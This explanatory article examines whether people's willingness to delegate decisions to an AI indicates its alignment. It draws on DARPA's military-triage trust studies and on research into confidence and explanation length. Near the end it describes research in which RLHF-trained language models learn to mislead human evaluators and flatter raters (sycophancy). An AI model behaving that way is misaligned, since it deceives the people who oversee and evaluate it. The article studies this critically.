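# Does Willingness to Delegate to an AI Show That It Is Aligned?

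## What is being asked when people say whom they would let decide

Willingness to delegate is a person's readiness to let someone or something else decide in their place. Researchers who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes measure it by showing people the choices a system has made and asking whether they would let it make the next one. They then treat a yes as evidence that the system is well aligned, meaning roughly that it acts as the people it works for want, or as it ought to. This inference is open to doubt because people may also favour a decision-maker that writes well, sounds sure of itself or resembles them.

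In an example from military medicine, an attacker and one of his victims both lie wounded, and there are too few people to treat both at once. One decision-maker treats the attacker first, and the other treats the victim first. A medic who doesn't know who or what the decision-makers are reads what each did in this scene and several like it, then says which one should take over. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes similar trials that Dstl ran in October 2025 with methods from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Medics reviewed the decisions of a "lead medic" and said whether they trusted that medic enough to delegate, before learning that the lead medic was an AI.

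In this research, the medic is the rater, the person who judges a decision-maker and says whether they would delegate to it. Evaluators use raters when they have no correct answers to score decisions against. They can judge a self-driving car by the rules of the road, but DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) concerns "difficult decisions", on which trusted experts disagree and no right answer exists. *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) therefore defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. The programme also computes an alignment score, which measures how closely a system's decisions match a person's on test cases, and examines whether people delegate more to systems with higher scores.

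That question is about whether alignment leads to willingness to delegate. Anyone who treats a high willingness to delegate as a sign of alignment is reasoning in the opposite direction, and must also assume that little else produces the same willingness.

### Delegation, advice, trust and reliance

Delegating a decision means letting another agent make it without seeking approval for each choice. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) distinguish delegation from splitting a task into parts, because delegation also transfers authority and responsibility, and someone has to answer for the outcome. An adviser only recommends, so the person who asked still makes the decision and is free to do something else.

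People treat consulting an AI differently from letting it act for them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) let participants pick one of three AI advisers or none. Participants chose "none" 12% of the time when deciding whom to consult and 38% of the time when deciding whom to let act on their behalf. Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026), in *Who lets AI take over?*, similarly separate acceptance of AI from delegation, since a person may grant that a system is technically capable and still not want it as a doctor or a teacher. In organisations, advising and deciding can be harder to separate. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that an AI that draws up the list of options can hold real authority even when a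 manager still signs off.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes trust, which is a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the AI model. A person trusts a model when they believe it can keep to some "contract", such as diagnosing correctly, and accept being vulnerable to what it does. A model is trustworthy if it can actually keep the contract, so people may trust a model that isn't trustworthy or fail to trust one that is.

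Reliance is a behavior, the extent to which people follow an adviser or let it act. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that people may have to rely on a system they trust little. Greater trust also does not always bring greater reliance. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on AI that explains its outputs, cites an experiment in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. More reliance is not always better. Raees and Papangelis reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. People who accept incorrect advice over-rely, and people who reject correct advice under-rely.

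The medic's answer is a stated willingness to delegate. It is more than an attitude because she is reporting what she would do, but it is not yet an act because no patient depends on her answer when she gives it.

### What "aligned" can mean

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Paul Christiano defines an AI as aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. An AI that is aligned in this sense may still fail, as a willing human assistant may. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) identifies another usage, in which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks users give it, so failures caused by a lack of skill also count as failures of alignment. Someone interpreting a delegation study therefore needs to distinguish an AI's aims from its skill.

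Rater-relative alignment means making the choices that a particular rater would make. Standard-based alignment means acting well by a standard outside the rater, such as a clinical guideline, patients' outcomes or a considered ethical judgement. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues for a standard-based target, the norms that fit an AI assistant's role, which are not the same as one individual's preferences. Competence is a system's ability to do what it sets out to do.

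An invented triage case shows the difference between making the choice a medic would make and following her guideline. A soldier from the medic's own unit has a broken leg, and a stranger is bleeding internally. The medic would treat her comrade first, but the guideline puts the more dangerous injury first. System A identifies both injuries correctly but treats the comrade first, as the medic would, because its designers set it to favour the unit. System B also identifies both injuries correctly, and it treats the stranger first, as the guideline requires. System C aims to follow the guideline, but it mistakes the internal bleeding for a bruise and so treats the comrade first, which happens to match the medic's choice.

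If the medic sees only the order of treatment, she cannot tell A from C. If she delegates to whichever system chose as she would have, she passes over the only one that is both competent and aligned by the guideline. More cases would expose C, which agrees with her only by luck, but an evaluator could not learn from any number of cases whether the medic or the guideline should be the standard. Checking what happened to the patients would not reliably show which system is aligned either. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) observes that an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none.

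There is some evidence that alignment and competence are partly distinct in real systems too. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) compares how well AI models identify the task a user wants with how well they perform tasks. Capability accounted for 43% of the differences between models on one set of tasks and 50% on another. A component unrelated to capability accounted for 39% on both, though on the first set this result fell just short of statistical significance. A rater impressed by a system's skill therefore has only partial evidence of its alignment.

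### How researchers put the question

The simplest instrument is a scale on which people rate how far they trust a decision-maker or, in a closely related version, how willing they would be to delegate to it. Yankouskaya and colleagues asked people in 35 countries to rate, on a four-point scale, their agreement with statements such as that they would let an AI doctor diagnose them. *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how likely they were to delegate a decision to the AI. The researchers counted 75 or more as a decision to delegate, so an answer of 70 counted as a decision not to. Headline figures for willingness to delegate can depend on such cut-offs.

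In a forced choice, raters see two decision-makers and must name one. McVay, de Visser and colleagues used both a trust rating and a forced choice in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. The forced choice gives a clear ranking, but a rater who would delegate to neither candidate still has to pick one, and that answer looks the same as an enthusiastic one. An option to refuse, like the one Park and colleagues offered, lets raters express that reluctance.

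In a paid choice, the rater's earnings depend on what the chosen delegate decides. This addresses Jacovi and colleagues' complaint about much of the literature, that asking people whether they trust a model on some trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness, because nobody stands to lose anything. But payment also creates a difficulty, since the experimenter must first choose which decisions earn money. Paying for decisions that match the rater's own rewards rater-relative alignment, while paying for correct diagnoses rewards meeting an outside standard. For a dilemma with no agreed answer, only the first kind of payment is easy to arrange.

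The remaining measure comes from psychologists' work on advice. In the usual procedure, which Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, set out, a person estimates some quantity, receives another estimate as advice, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

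Suppose someone estimates that a jar holds 100 coins, hears an adviser say 140, and settles on 110. The first two estimates were 40 apart and the person moved 10 toward the adviser's, so the weight is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they averaged the two estimates, and 1 means they adopted the advice. If the person had instead moved away from the advice, to 90, the weight would have been −0.25.

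If the adviser had also said 100, the weight would be undefined because the denominator would be zero. Someone who then stays at 100 may be following the adviser or ignoring them. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how patients with schizophrenia take advice, excluded 2.33% of answers for this reason. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns that advice very close to the first estimate also causes problems. With a first estimate of 100 and advice of 101, a final answer of 103 gives a weight of 3, though the person has hardly changed their estimate.

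Løhre and Halkjelsvik report a mean weight of 0.39 from a meta-analysis of such experiments, but people do not typically move 39% of the way. Their weights tend to cluster at 0, 0.5 and 1, because many keep their own answer, move halfway or switch completely.

Weight of advice measures how much people rely on advice, but not whether the advice deserved it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's prediction. The experts did better overall with the AI, but the study also recorded a rate of about 7% for cases in which an expert who had been right alone gave way to a wrong prediction. Even a weight of 1 is not delegation, since the person saw the advice and could have refused it.

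### When an answer tracks alignment

These measures are evidence of alignment only so far as they track alignment. Raters' answers should change when a system's alignment changes and its style stays fixed, but not when only its style changes. Style here means surface cues, such as length, formatting, warmth or confidence, that can change while the decision remains the same. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) draws a similar boundary, allowing a system to adapt its examples and register to its audience but not to relabel a bad plan as good because the audience likes it.

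Jacovi and colleagues give the reasoning behind the requirement on alignment. They call trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted when something else does, such as a polished interface. Well-funded developers tend to build both better models and better-looking interfaces, so a user who trusts a model because of its interface will often be right. But that user's trust would not fall if someone quietly damaged the model. Jacovi and colleagues therefore propose measuring trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust is warranted. A rater could pass this test and still be swayed by presentation, so an evaluator must vary style separately.

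Many comparisons change both alignment and writing style at once. Suppose an evaluator shows raters a new system that is aligned and writes polished answers, and an old one that is misaligned and writes plain answers. The figures, which are invented, give the share of raters who would delegate to each.

| | Polished | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 80% | not tested |
| Misaligned | not tested | 40% |

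The new system's 40-point lead is compatible with very different raters. If they care only about alignment, the aligned plain system would score 80% and the misaligned polished one 40%. If they care only about polish, those two figures swap. Raters might also care about both. For example, if the aligned plain system scored 65% and the misaligned polished one 55%, alignment would be worth 25 points at either level of polish, and polish 15 points at either level of alignment. Recruiting more raters for the two systems already tested would make the 80% and 40% figures more precise, but only testing the two untested combinations can distinguish between these readings.

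The evaluator also has to say which kind of alignment the rows stand for. In the triage case above, System A belongs in the upper row if alignment is measured against the medic and in the lower row if it is measured against the guideline, so the same ratings could rise with one kind of alignment and fall with the other. A blinded comparison, in which raters do not learn who or what produced each answer, keeps the adviser's label from affecting the result, but differences in style can still affect it.

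There are three views of what people's answers reflect. The first is that people are more willing to delegate to a system whose decisions fit their values, so their answers indicate how aligned it is. The second is that people are more willing to delegate to a system whose responses are longer, more polished or more confident, whether or not it decides better. The third is that their answers depend largely on whether they believe the adviser is a human or a machine, and on the kind of task they would be handing over.

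## The case that willingness to delegate tracks alignment

The best evidence for the first view comes from In the Moment, the DARPA programme whose methods Dstl used in its trials. DARPA's call for research proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), asked for algorithms that could take over triage with no human checking each decision. Triage means deciding which casualties to treat first when there isn't enough help for all of them.

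Experienced medics often disagree about triage, and there is no single right answer, so DARPA needed a way to evaluate algorithms without counting errors. It borrowed one from medical imaging, where radiologists disagree about the exact edge of an organ or tumour. Researchers in that field count an algorithm as comparable to a human if its outline falls within the range of outlines that experts draw. DARPA wanted to evaluate algorithms' decisions in the same way.

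The argument that willingness to delegate is a sign of alignment starts from risk. DARPA takes its definition of trust from the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, for whom trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. If a decision has a right answer, the main risk in delegating it is that the delegate gets it wrong. But if it has no right answer and the delegate is medically competent, the main remaining risk is that the delegate will weigh things differently from the person who has to answer for the result. A medic who has read several of the delegate's decisions can judge that risk because she knows what she would have done. She should therefore be more willing to delegate the next decision the more closely the delegate's priorities match hers.

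DARPA illustrates this with a senior trauma surgeon who commands a field hospital and would probably have to answer for an algorithm's decisions as well as her staff's. She would let an algorithm work unsupervised only if it were tuned to her in particular. This is rater-relative alignment, and whether it is good for an algorithm to share one surgeon's priorities is a separate question.

### How the experiment works

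The researchers first ask the medic a series of short triage questions, which the programme calls probes. Each probe forces a choice that reveals how strongly she holds a particular priority, which the programme calls an attribute. McVay and colleagues measured four attributes. Merit focus is the extent to which she ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation, so a medic with a high score treats the victim before the attacker. Affiliation focus is the extent to which she favours patients who are close to her own military unit. Personal safety is the priority she gives to protecting herself when treating casualties could endanger her. Search or stay is the extent to which she looks for more casualties instead of treating those already found.

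These scores seem to reflect more than how people answer questionnaires. McVay and colleagues also put people in a virtual-reality emergency with few constraints on their actions. The scores predicted the order in which people treated patients and whom they evacuated.

The next step is to build a decision-maker with known priorities. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of triage scenarios labelled with the attributes that guide each decision. Developers can then instruct a language model to decide as a person high or low in one of those attributes would. *ALIGN* (2025) includes a scenario with a thief and someone who tried to stop him. When the researchers set the model to a high level of "moral desert", an attribute much like merit focus, it chose to treat the person who had tried to stop the thief first, and gave that person's greater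 "moral merit" as the reason. Kitware (2025), a software company that builds decision-makers for the programme, found that earlier methods such as these didn't allow fine adjustment and were affected by the models' own biases, so it developed a method based on regression to give more control.

For each medic, McVay and colleagues selected the setting closest to her own scores and the one furthest from them. They also included a baseline decision-maker with no information about the attributes. DARPA had suggested that developers make the baseline by switching off the attribute settings in the aligned system. If they did, the two should have about the same medical skill, so a medic who prefers the aligned one is unlikely to be choosing it for greater skill.

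Finally, the medic reads the decisions without knowing who or what made them, rates how much she trusts each decision-maker, and says which one she would delegate to.

### Turning agreement into a score

In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) describe how they calculated the alignment score in earlier studies for the programme. They first tried giving each person a single value per attribute, but the resulting scores bunched between about 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for systems that the team had deliberately built to match. A single value also hides how consistent someone is. A medic who always makes moderate choices may have the same average as one who swings between extremes.

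Cohn and colleagues therefore represented each medic by a probability distribution, which records how often she leans each way, and did the same for the AI. They compared the two with a standard measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

P is the medic's distribution, Q is the AI's, and M is the average of the two. D(P‖M) measures how far P departs from M by summing P(x) × log₂[P(x) ÷ M(x)] over every possible choice x. It is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

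A lower divergence means closer alignment. Suppose a medic puts the more survivable patient first in 80% of cases. An AI that also does so in 80% of cases has a divergence of 0 from her. If the AI does so in only 20% of cases, the average M is an even split and the divergence is about 0.28. If the medic always chose the more survivable patient and the AI never did, the divergence would be 1.

### Results from military medics

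McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of whom were combat medics, and report results for up to 64 of them. When the decision-makers differed on a single attribute, 63 people gave 189 ratings, and trust rose with alignment (B = 0.257, p = .002, r = .22). When the decision-makers differed on several attributes, 64 people gave 256 ratings, and the relationship was nearly the same (B = 0.289, p < .001, r = .23). B is the estimated rise in the trust rating for each one-unit rise in the alignment score. The correlation r ranges from −1 to 1 and doesn't depend on the units of either scale.

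Alignment also predicted which decision-maker people would delegate to. For each one-unit rise in alignment, the odds of preferring the aligned system to the baseline were 2.75 times as high. If a medic was equally likely to pick either, a one-unit rise would increase her chance of picking the aligned system from 50% to 73%. McVay and colleagues don't give the size of a unit, so the ratio shows the direction of the effect more clearly than its strength. In forced choices, "delegators" chose the aligned system over the baseline 85% of the time. A later article on triage in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* makes the same claim in its title, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025).

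Presentation alone cannot easily explain such results. A system that treats comrades first is the best match for one medic and the worst match for another. If it also writes well, its writing will increase the apparent effect of alignment in the first medic's ratings and reduce it in the second's. Over many medics with different priorities, the effect of the writing should cancel out.

This argument works only if the medics have different priorities. If nearly all of them think a lightly wounded comrade should wait his turn, the comrade-first system is the worst match for nearly everyone, and its low ratings could come from clumsy wording or from choices that most people find objectionable. A researcher could check by comparing the ratings each decision-maker receives from medics who share its priorities with those it receives from medics who don't. McVay and colleagues report only the overall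 relationship between alignment and trust.

### How a correlation of .22 fits with 85%

Squaring the correlation (r = .22) shows that about 5% of the variation in trust ratings was associated with alignment as the researchers measured it, and roughly 95% was unrelated. That seems hard to reconcile with a system that wins 85% of its contests.

Both figures can be true because people use rating scales differently. Suppose four medics rate the baseline 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of 5, and each rates the aligned system half a point higher. The correlation between alignment and trust across these eight ratings is only .22, since most of the variation comes from how generous each medic is. Yet all four medics prefer the aligned system. In a forced choice, each person compares the two systems directly, so how generously she rates doesn't affect the result, and a narrow preference counts as much as a strong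 one.

If each medic's ratings of the two systems were otherwise unrelated, a correlation of .22 would mean that the aligned system got the higher rating only about 63% of the time. To reach about 85%, a medic's two ratings would have to be correlated at about .9, which is high for trust ratings. Both calculations assume that ratings follow a bell curve and that raters see the two systems equally often. The forced choice may therefore have brought out something that the ratings missed, perhaps because differences are easier to notice when people compare two decision-makers directly. It's also possible that the 85% leaves some people out.

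The gap also appears when the results are compared with DARPA's targets. In its 2022 table of goals, DARPA asked for a 60% preference for the aligned system in the first phase and 85% in the second, though the accompanying text gives 80% for the second phase. The reported 85% meets either target. DARPA also wanted the alignment score and a trust scale to reach an intraclass correlation of 0.3 in the first phase and 0.5 in the second. An intraclass correlation also falls when two measures differ in level or spread, so it is normally no higher than r. Correlations of .22 and .23 therefore fall short even of the first-phase goal. DARPA called these goals preliminary and allowed the evaluators to propose others.

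Someone defending the first view can reasonably answer that evaluators care more about choices than ratings, and that a choice is closer to delegation. But the weak correlation limits what anyone can infer from a single trust rating. A medic who gives one system 4 out of 5 may be responding to its priorities, or she may give nearly everything a 4.

### Who counts as a delegator

The word "delegators" might mean everyone who took part, or only those who were willing to delegate at all. McVay and colleagues don't define it or say whether anyone could refuse both systems. Cohn and colleagues use it for the participants who reviewed and rated decisions, regardless of their answers, which suggests that it is the programme's name for a rater. That makes it more likely, though not certain, that the 85% covers everyone.

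The 85% figure could greatly overstate how often medics would delegate to the aligned system. Park and colleagues' participants refused to let any AI adviser act for them 38% of the time. If the researchers had dropped refusals from the data, and the medics had refused both systems that often, they would have chosen the aligned system in 85% of the remaining 62% of cases, or about 53% of all cases. If the medics could not refuse, the 85% may include some reluctant choices. The figure is good evidence that people prefer aligned systems to unaligned ones, but much weaker evidence that they are willing to delegate to them.

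DARPA originally planned to mix an experienced triage professional's responses in with the algorithms', partly as a control and partly to find out whether raters preferred human decisions to algorithmic ones. McVay and colleagues list only aligned, baseline and misaligned AI decision-makers, and don't mention a human control. Without one, we can't tell from their results whether a medic who picks the aligned AI over the baseline would also pick it over a capable colleague, or whether matching her priorities narrows the gap between the AI and the colleague.

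### Earlier studies in the programme

The first attempt to find the relationship did not find it. Cohn and colleagues worked with two other attributes. Volume of life is a preference for saving as many people as possible, even if that means treating several moderately injured patients instead of one who is critically hurt. Quality of life is a preference for patients who are likely to recover well enough to manage daily life. Participants saw only the decisions of anonymous decision-makers, without explanations, so eloquent reasoning could not have persuaded them.

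In a trial run with 32 military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics, alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. Cohn and colleagues partly attributed this to poor measurement. They had estimated that a reliable profile needed 30 to 50 questions per person in each scenario, but they asked about 12 for each attribute.

Their explanation is plausible because measurement error makes real relationships look weaker. An observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. For example, with invented reliabilities of 0.6 for both the alignment score and the trust rating, a true correlation of .37 would show up as .22. The same reasoning applies to the later results with military medics, where the real link between alignment and trust could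 be stronger than it looks.

In the next study, the researchers added estimates of how severe each patient's injuries were, to make the stakes clearer, and showed participants the options that each decision-maker had turned down. Alignment now predicted trust and delegation for volume of life but not for quality of life. The researchers then devised a new scoring method, which compared each participant's answers with patterns from a larger group of people. With the recalculated scores, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes.

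The recalculation is weaker evidence than the original test. When the researchers developed the new scores, they already knew that the old ones had failed for quality of life, and DARPA had asked from the outset for an alignment score that would indicate users' trust. If a team revises a measure until it predicts trust, the measure's success on the same data is partly a result of the revisions. A better test is to keep the method unchanged and apply it to new people and attributes. The study by McVay and colleagues comes closer to this, since it found the relationship with four different attributes. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* says that the programme's first phase showed that alignment increases trust and willingness to delegate, but it does not mention a trial run that found neither effect.

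### A pilot with civilians

Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, tried a simpler version on 263 people with no medical training, most of them recruited through Reddit. Each participant made choices in four triage scenarios, then saw what an artificial decision-maker had chosen in four similar ones. The researchers changed the details so that participants wouldn't immediately recognise the dilemmas. For example, if a child's future quality of life was at stake in the first version, the second also featured a child, but of the other sex and with a different injury. One group saw an explanation for each choice, another could open one by pressing a button, and a third received none.

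Participants had 1.87 times the odds of giving a higher trust rating when the decision-maker made the same choice they did (p = .02). For example, if half of participants would give at least a certain rating to a decision-maker that disagreed with them, about 65% would give at least that rating to one that agreed. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 3.3, calculated from its standard error.

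This alignment score is much cruder than the one for the medics. Smith and colleagues scored a pair of choices 1 if they matched and 0 if they were opposites. The score therefore can't distinguish a decision-maker that shares the participant's priorities from one that happens to choose the same patient, as System C did when it mistook internal bleeding for a bruise.

The questionnaire is a bigger problem because only some of its statements were about whether the decision-maker was trustworthy. Others were about whether its approach to decisions matched the participant's own. A participant who has just seen the decision-maker make the same choice they did can agree that its approach is similar without trusting it any more than before. The questionnaire would then produce some link between alignment and "trust" even if agreement had no effect on trust.

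Smith and colleagues also state in their abstract that explanations had the greatest effect on people who already agreed with the AI. Their statistical model doesn't support this. Its two interaction terms, which test whether the effect of agreement differs between the explanation groups, are not close to statistical significance (p = .89 and p = .36). In the model's estimates, showing an explanation instead of omitting it had a larger effect when the decision-maker disagreed with the participant, multiplying the odds of higher trust by about 1.5, compared with about 1.1 when it agreed. In their discussion, Smith and colleagues accept that they found no clear support for trust being highest when people get both agreement and an explanation.

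The pilot's best support for the first view comes from the group that received no explanations. These participants saw the decision-maker's choices but not the reasoning behind them, and alignment still correlated with trust, at .12 among those from Reddit and .27 among the 19 from Amazon's crowdsourcing site MTurk. Long or polished explanations can't account for this correlation, but the overlap in the questionnaire might.

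### Goals that the experimenter assigns

An experiment at Arizona State University produced the most clear-cut result. Lee (2024), in *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, asked 132 people to imagine they were primary care physicians who could treat only 13 of 20 patients. Each patient carried points for profit, for the relationship with the clinic, and for the severity of their condition. Participants had to maximize each total while meeting a target for the difference between points. They then met a collaborator that had made its own selection. Lee randomly assigned each participant a collaborator with the same goals or different ones, and described it as either a human or an automated system. Participants could keep their own selection or adopt the collaborator's.

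No participant delegated to a collaborator whose goals differed from their own. When the collaborator's goals were similar, participants delegated more often to the human than to the automated system, although Lee had predicted the reverse.

The first of these findings comes from a different kind of test than the programme's result, so it isn't a purer version of it. The medics brought their own priorities to the experiment, whereas Lee gave participants goals and a scoring system. Lee's participants also learned the collaborator's point totals before they decided, and could compare them with the targets. Rejecting a selection that does badly on those targets depends more on arithmetic than on a sense of shared values, and it also involves judging how well the collaborator did the task. Because participants knew what the collaborator recommended, they were closer to accepting or rejecting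 advice than to handing over a decision they hadn't seen.

The experiment does show that people can act on a difference in goals when it is obvious. Medics in the DARPA studies had to infer a decision-maker's priorities from a handful of choices, which may be one reason the relationship there was so much weaker.

### The UK trials and the programme's wider aims

DARPA's aims extend beyond triage. *In the Moment*, the agency's current description of the programme, presents it as research on whether aligning "super intelligence" with individual humans affects their willingness to delegate, and includes the aim of a theory that would predict delegation across different fields. Kitware reports that the second phase, which began in April 2025, extends the work to cybersecurity. The effect may be unusually easy to find in triage, because the scenarios set one priority against another, raters get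 the relevant medical facts, and a few choices are enough to show a decision-maker's priorities. In a field where priorities are harder to infer from decisions, raters would have less evidence beyond how the decision-maker presents itself.

Dstl's October 2025 trials at Merville Barracks in Colchester and Brize Norton in Oxfordshire could show whether the finding also holds in the UK armed forces. The researchers measured each medic's priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality, and used an AI to imitate a lead medic who either shared those priorities or didn't. They looked at merit focus and affiliation focus, as McVay and colleagues had, and at the number of lives saved and patients' later quality of life, which Cohn and colleagues had had trouble with. Dstl published no results when it described the trials in March 2026, and UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield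 medical decisions* reported that the analysis was still under way.

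## The case that it rewards length, polish and confidence

The medics in the DARPA studies judged decision-makers mainly by their choices. Most people who consider handing a decision to an AI also see its explanations, which in current systems are often long and well written. According to the second view, people respond to this writing because presentation is easier to see than quality. Checking whether a treatment plan is right takes medical knowledge and time, but anyone can notice that it is long, neatly laid out and confidently worded.

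A developer can lengthen an AI's answer or remove its doubts without changing the decision. If raters then become more willing to delegate to the AI, the increase reflects something other than alignment. Raters do have some reason to use length and confidence as cues, since someone who knows a subject well can usually say more about it and has better grounds for being sure. Most of the evidence that raters reward length, polish and confidence concerns which answers people believe or prefer. It bears on delegation to the extent that people delegate to whoever they think is right.

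### Confidence

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, showed college students two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the stocks given a 70% chance of rising did rise. The other was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and Wake Forest University, where Stone taught, reported that two thirds of them would rather hire that adviser.

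Suppose two advisers expect the same ten stocks to rise. One puts the chance at 70% each time, the other at 95%, and seven of the stocks rise. Both were right about the direction equally often, but the first gave more accurate percentages. Price and Stone found that an adviser's confidence affected how knowledgeable students thought the adviser was and, in the third experiment, how many correct judgements they thought the adviser had made. They explain this by a "confidence heuristic", a rule of thumb that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

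Advisers may take advantage of people's preference for confidence. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) cite research in which people were more likely to choose advisers who gave more precise estimates. They also cite work suggesting that some advisers knowingly overstate their confidence because they expect to gain from it.

Overconfidence can also make an adviser less credible. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that mistakes damaged witnesses' credibility more when the witnesses had been confident about them. In one experiment, described in the British magazine The Psychologist, people at first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than an unconfident one. After learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. MacCoun, Spellman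 and Tenney conclude that people take confidence as a sign of being right only until they have evidence of how well a person's confidence matches their accuracy.

*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested what happens when that evidence is missing. Participants estimated people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, received an adviser's estimate, and could then revise their own. The researchers invented the adviser and independently varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser sounded sure. In the first study, participants learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs, but not after the last five. They gave the lowest credibility ratings to confident advisers who were wrong, 2.23 out of 5, compared with 2.84 for advisers who were wrong but had expressed doubt. How far participants moved toward the advice depended on the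 adviser's accuracy, not confidence.

The second study included a group who received no feedback, and there the pattern reversed. The weight of advice was 0.93 for confident advisers and 0.60 for unconfident ones, and accuracy made no difference. If a participant had guessed 150 pounds and the adviser said 180, these weights would mean moving to about 178 pounds for a confident adviser and 168 for a hesitant one. (Sah and colleagues ignored the direction of the change, so their measure would also count someone who moved away from the advice as persuaded.)

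Another group could buy feedback with tickets for a prize draw. Of those with an unconfident adviser, 53% bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Confidence made people less likely to seek evidence that could have shown that the confidence was unjustified. If the same is true of delegation, people may supervise a confident AI less as well as hand it more decisions.

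Studies of whom people would let decide usually resemble the condition without feedback, because raters read some decisions and answer without learning how the patients fared. Such feedback may be impossible for the dilemmas DARPA cares about, because they have no agreed answer that could show a confident decision-maker to be wrong. A medic can still find out that a decision-maker misjudged an injury, but not that it was too confident about whom to treat first.

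Confidence can also make a forecaster seem less expert. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) identified people who tend to think twice using the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems whose intuitive answers are wrong. People with low scores took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those with high scores tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation seemed to justify certainty. Forecasters also seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. Confident wording is therefore unlikely to raise every system's ratings by the same amount, so an evaluator cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed number. The size and even the direction of the effect may depend on the raters.

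### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested confidence and length together. They took answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions from three older language models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o) and had the models write nine kinds of explanation. Each explanation opened by stating that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and was either long, short or only that statement. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Participants then estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

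People gave higher probabilities when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer. The researchers balanced the styles across questions, so the questions with long explanations were no easier on average than the rest.

Longer explanations made people surer without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues calculated the chance that a participant would rate a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The figure was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when participants saw only the answer and a statement of confidence.

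Most participants had no expertise in the multiple-choice subjects. When they had to answer those questions themselves with the model's help, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. A specialist might find the error in a long explanation that reassures a layperson, so the result applies best to people who delegate because they cannot do the task themselves, which is a common reason to delegate.

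### Training on approval

Surface cues matter more once developers train systems on raters' judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that are predicted to score highly. If raters approve of some wrong answers because they sound right, training will favour answers of that kind, even if no one intends it. The same pressure can teach a model to flatter its raters, which is called sycophancy.

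In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in two small models of the time. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and they were paid more for correct judgments. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

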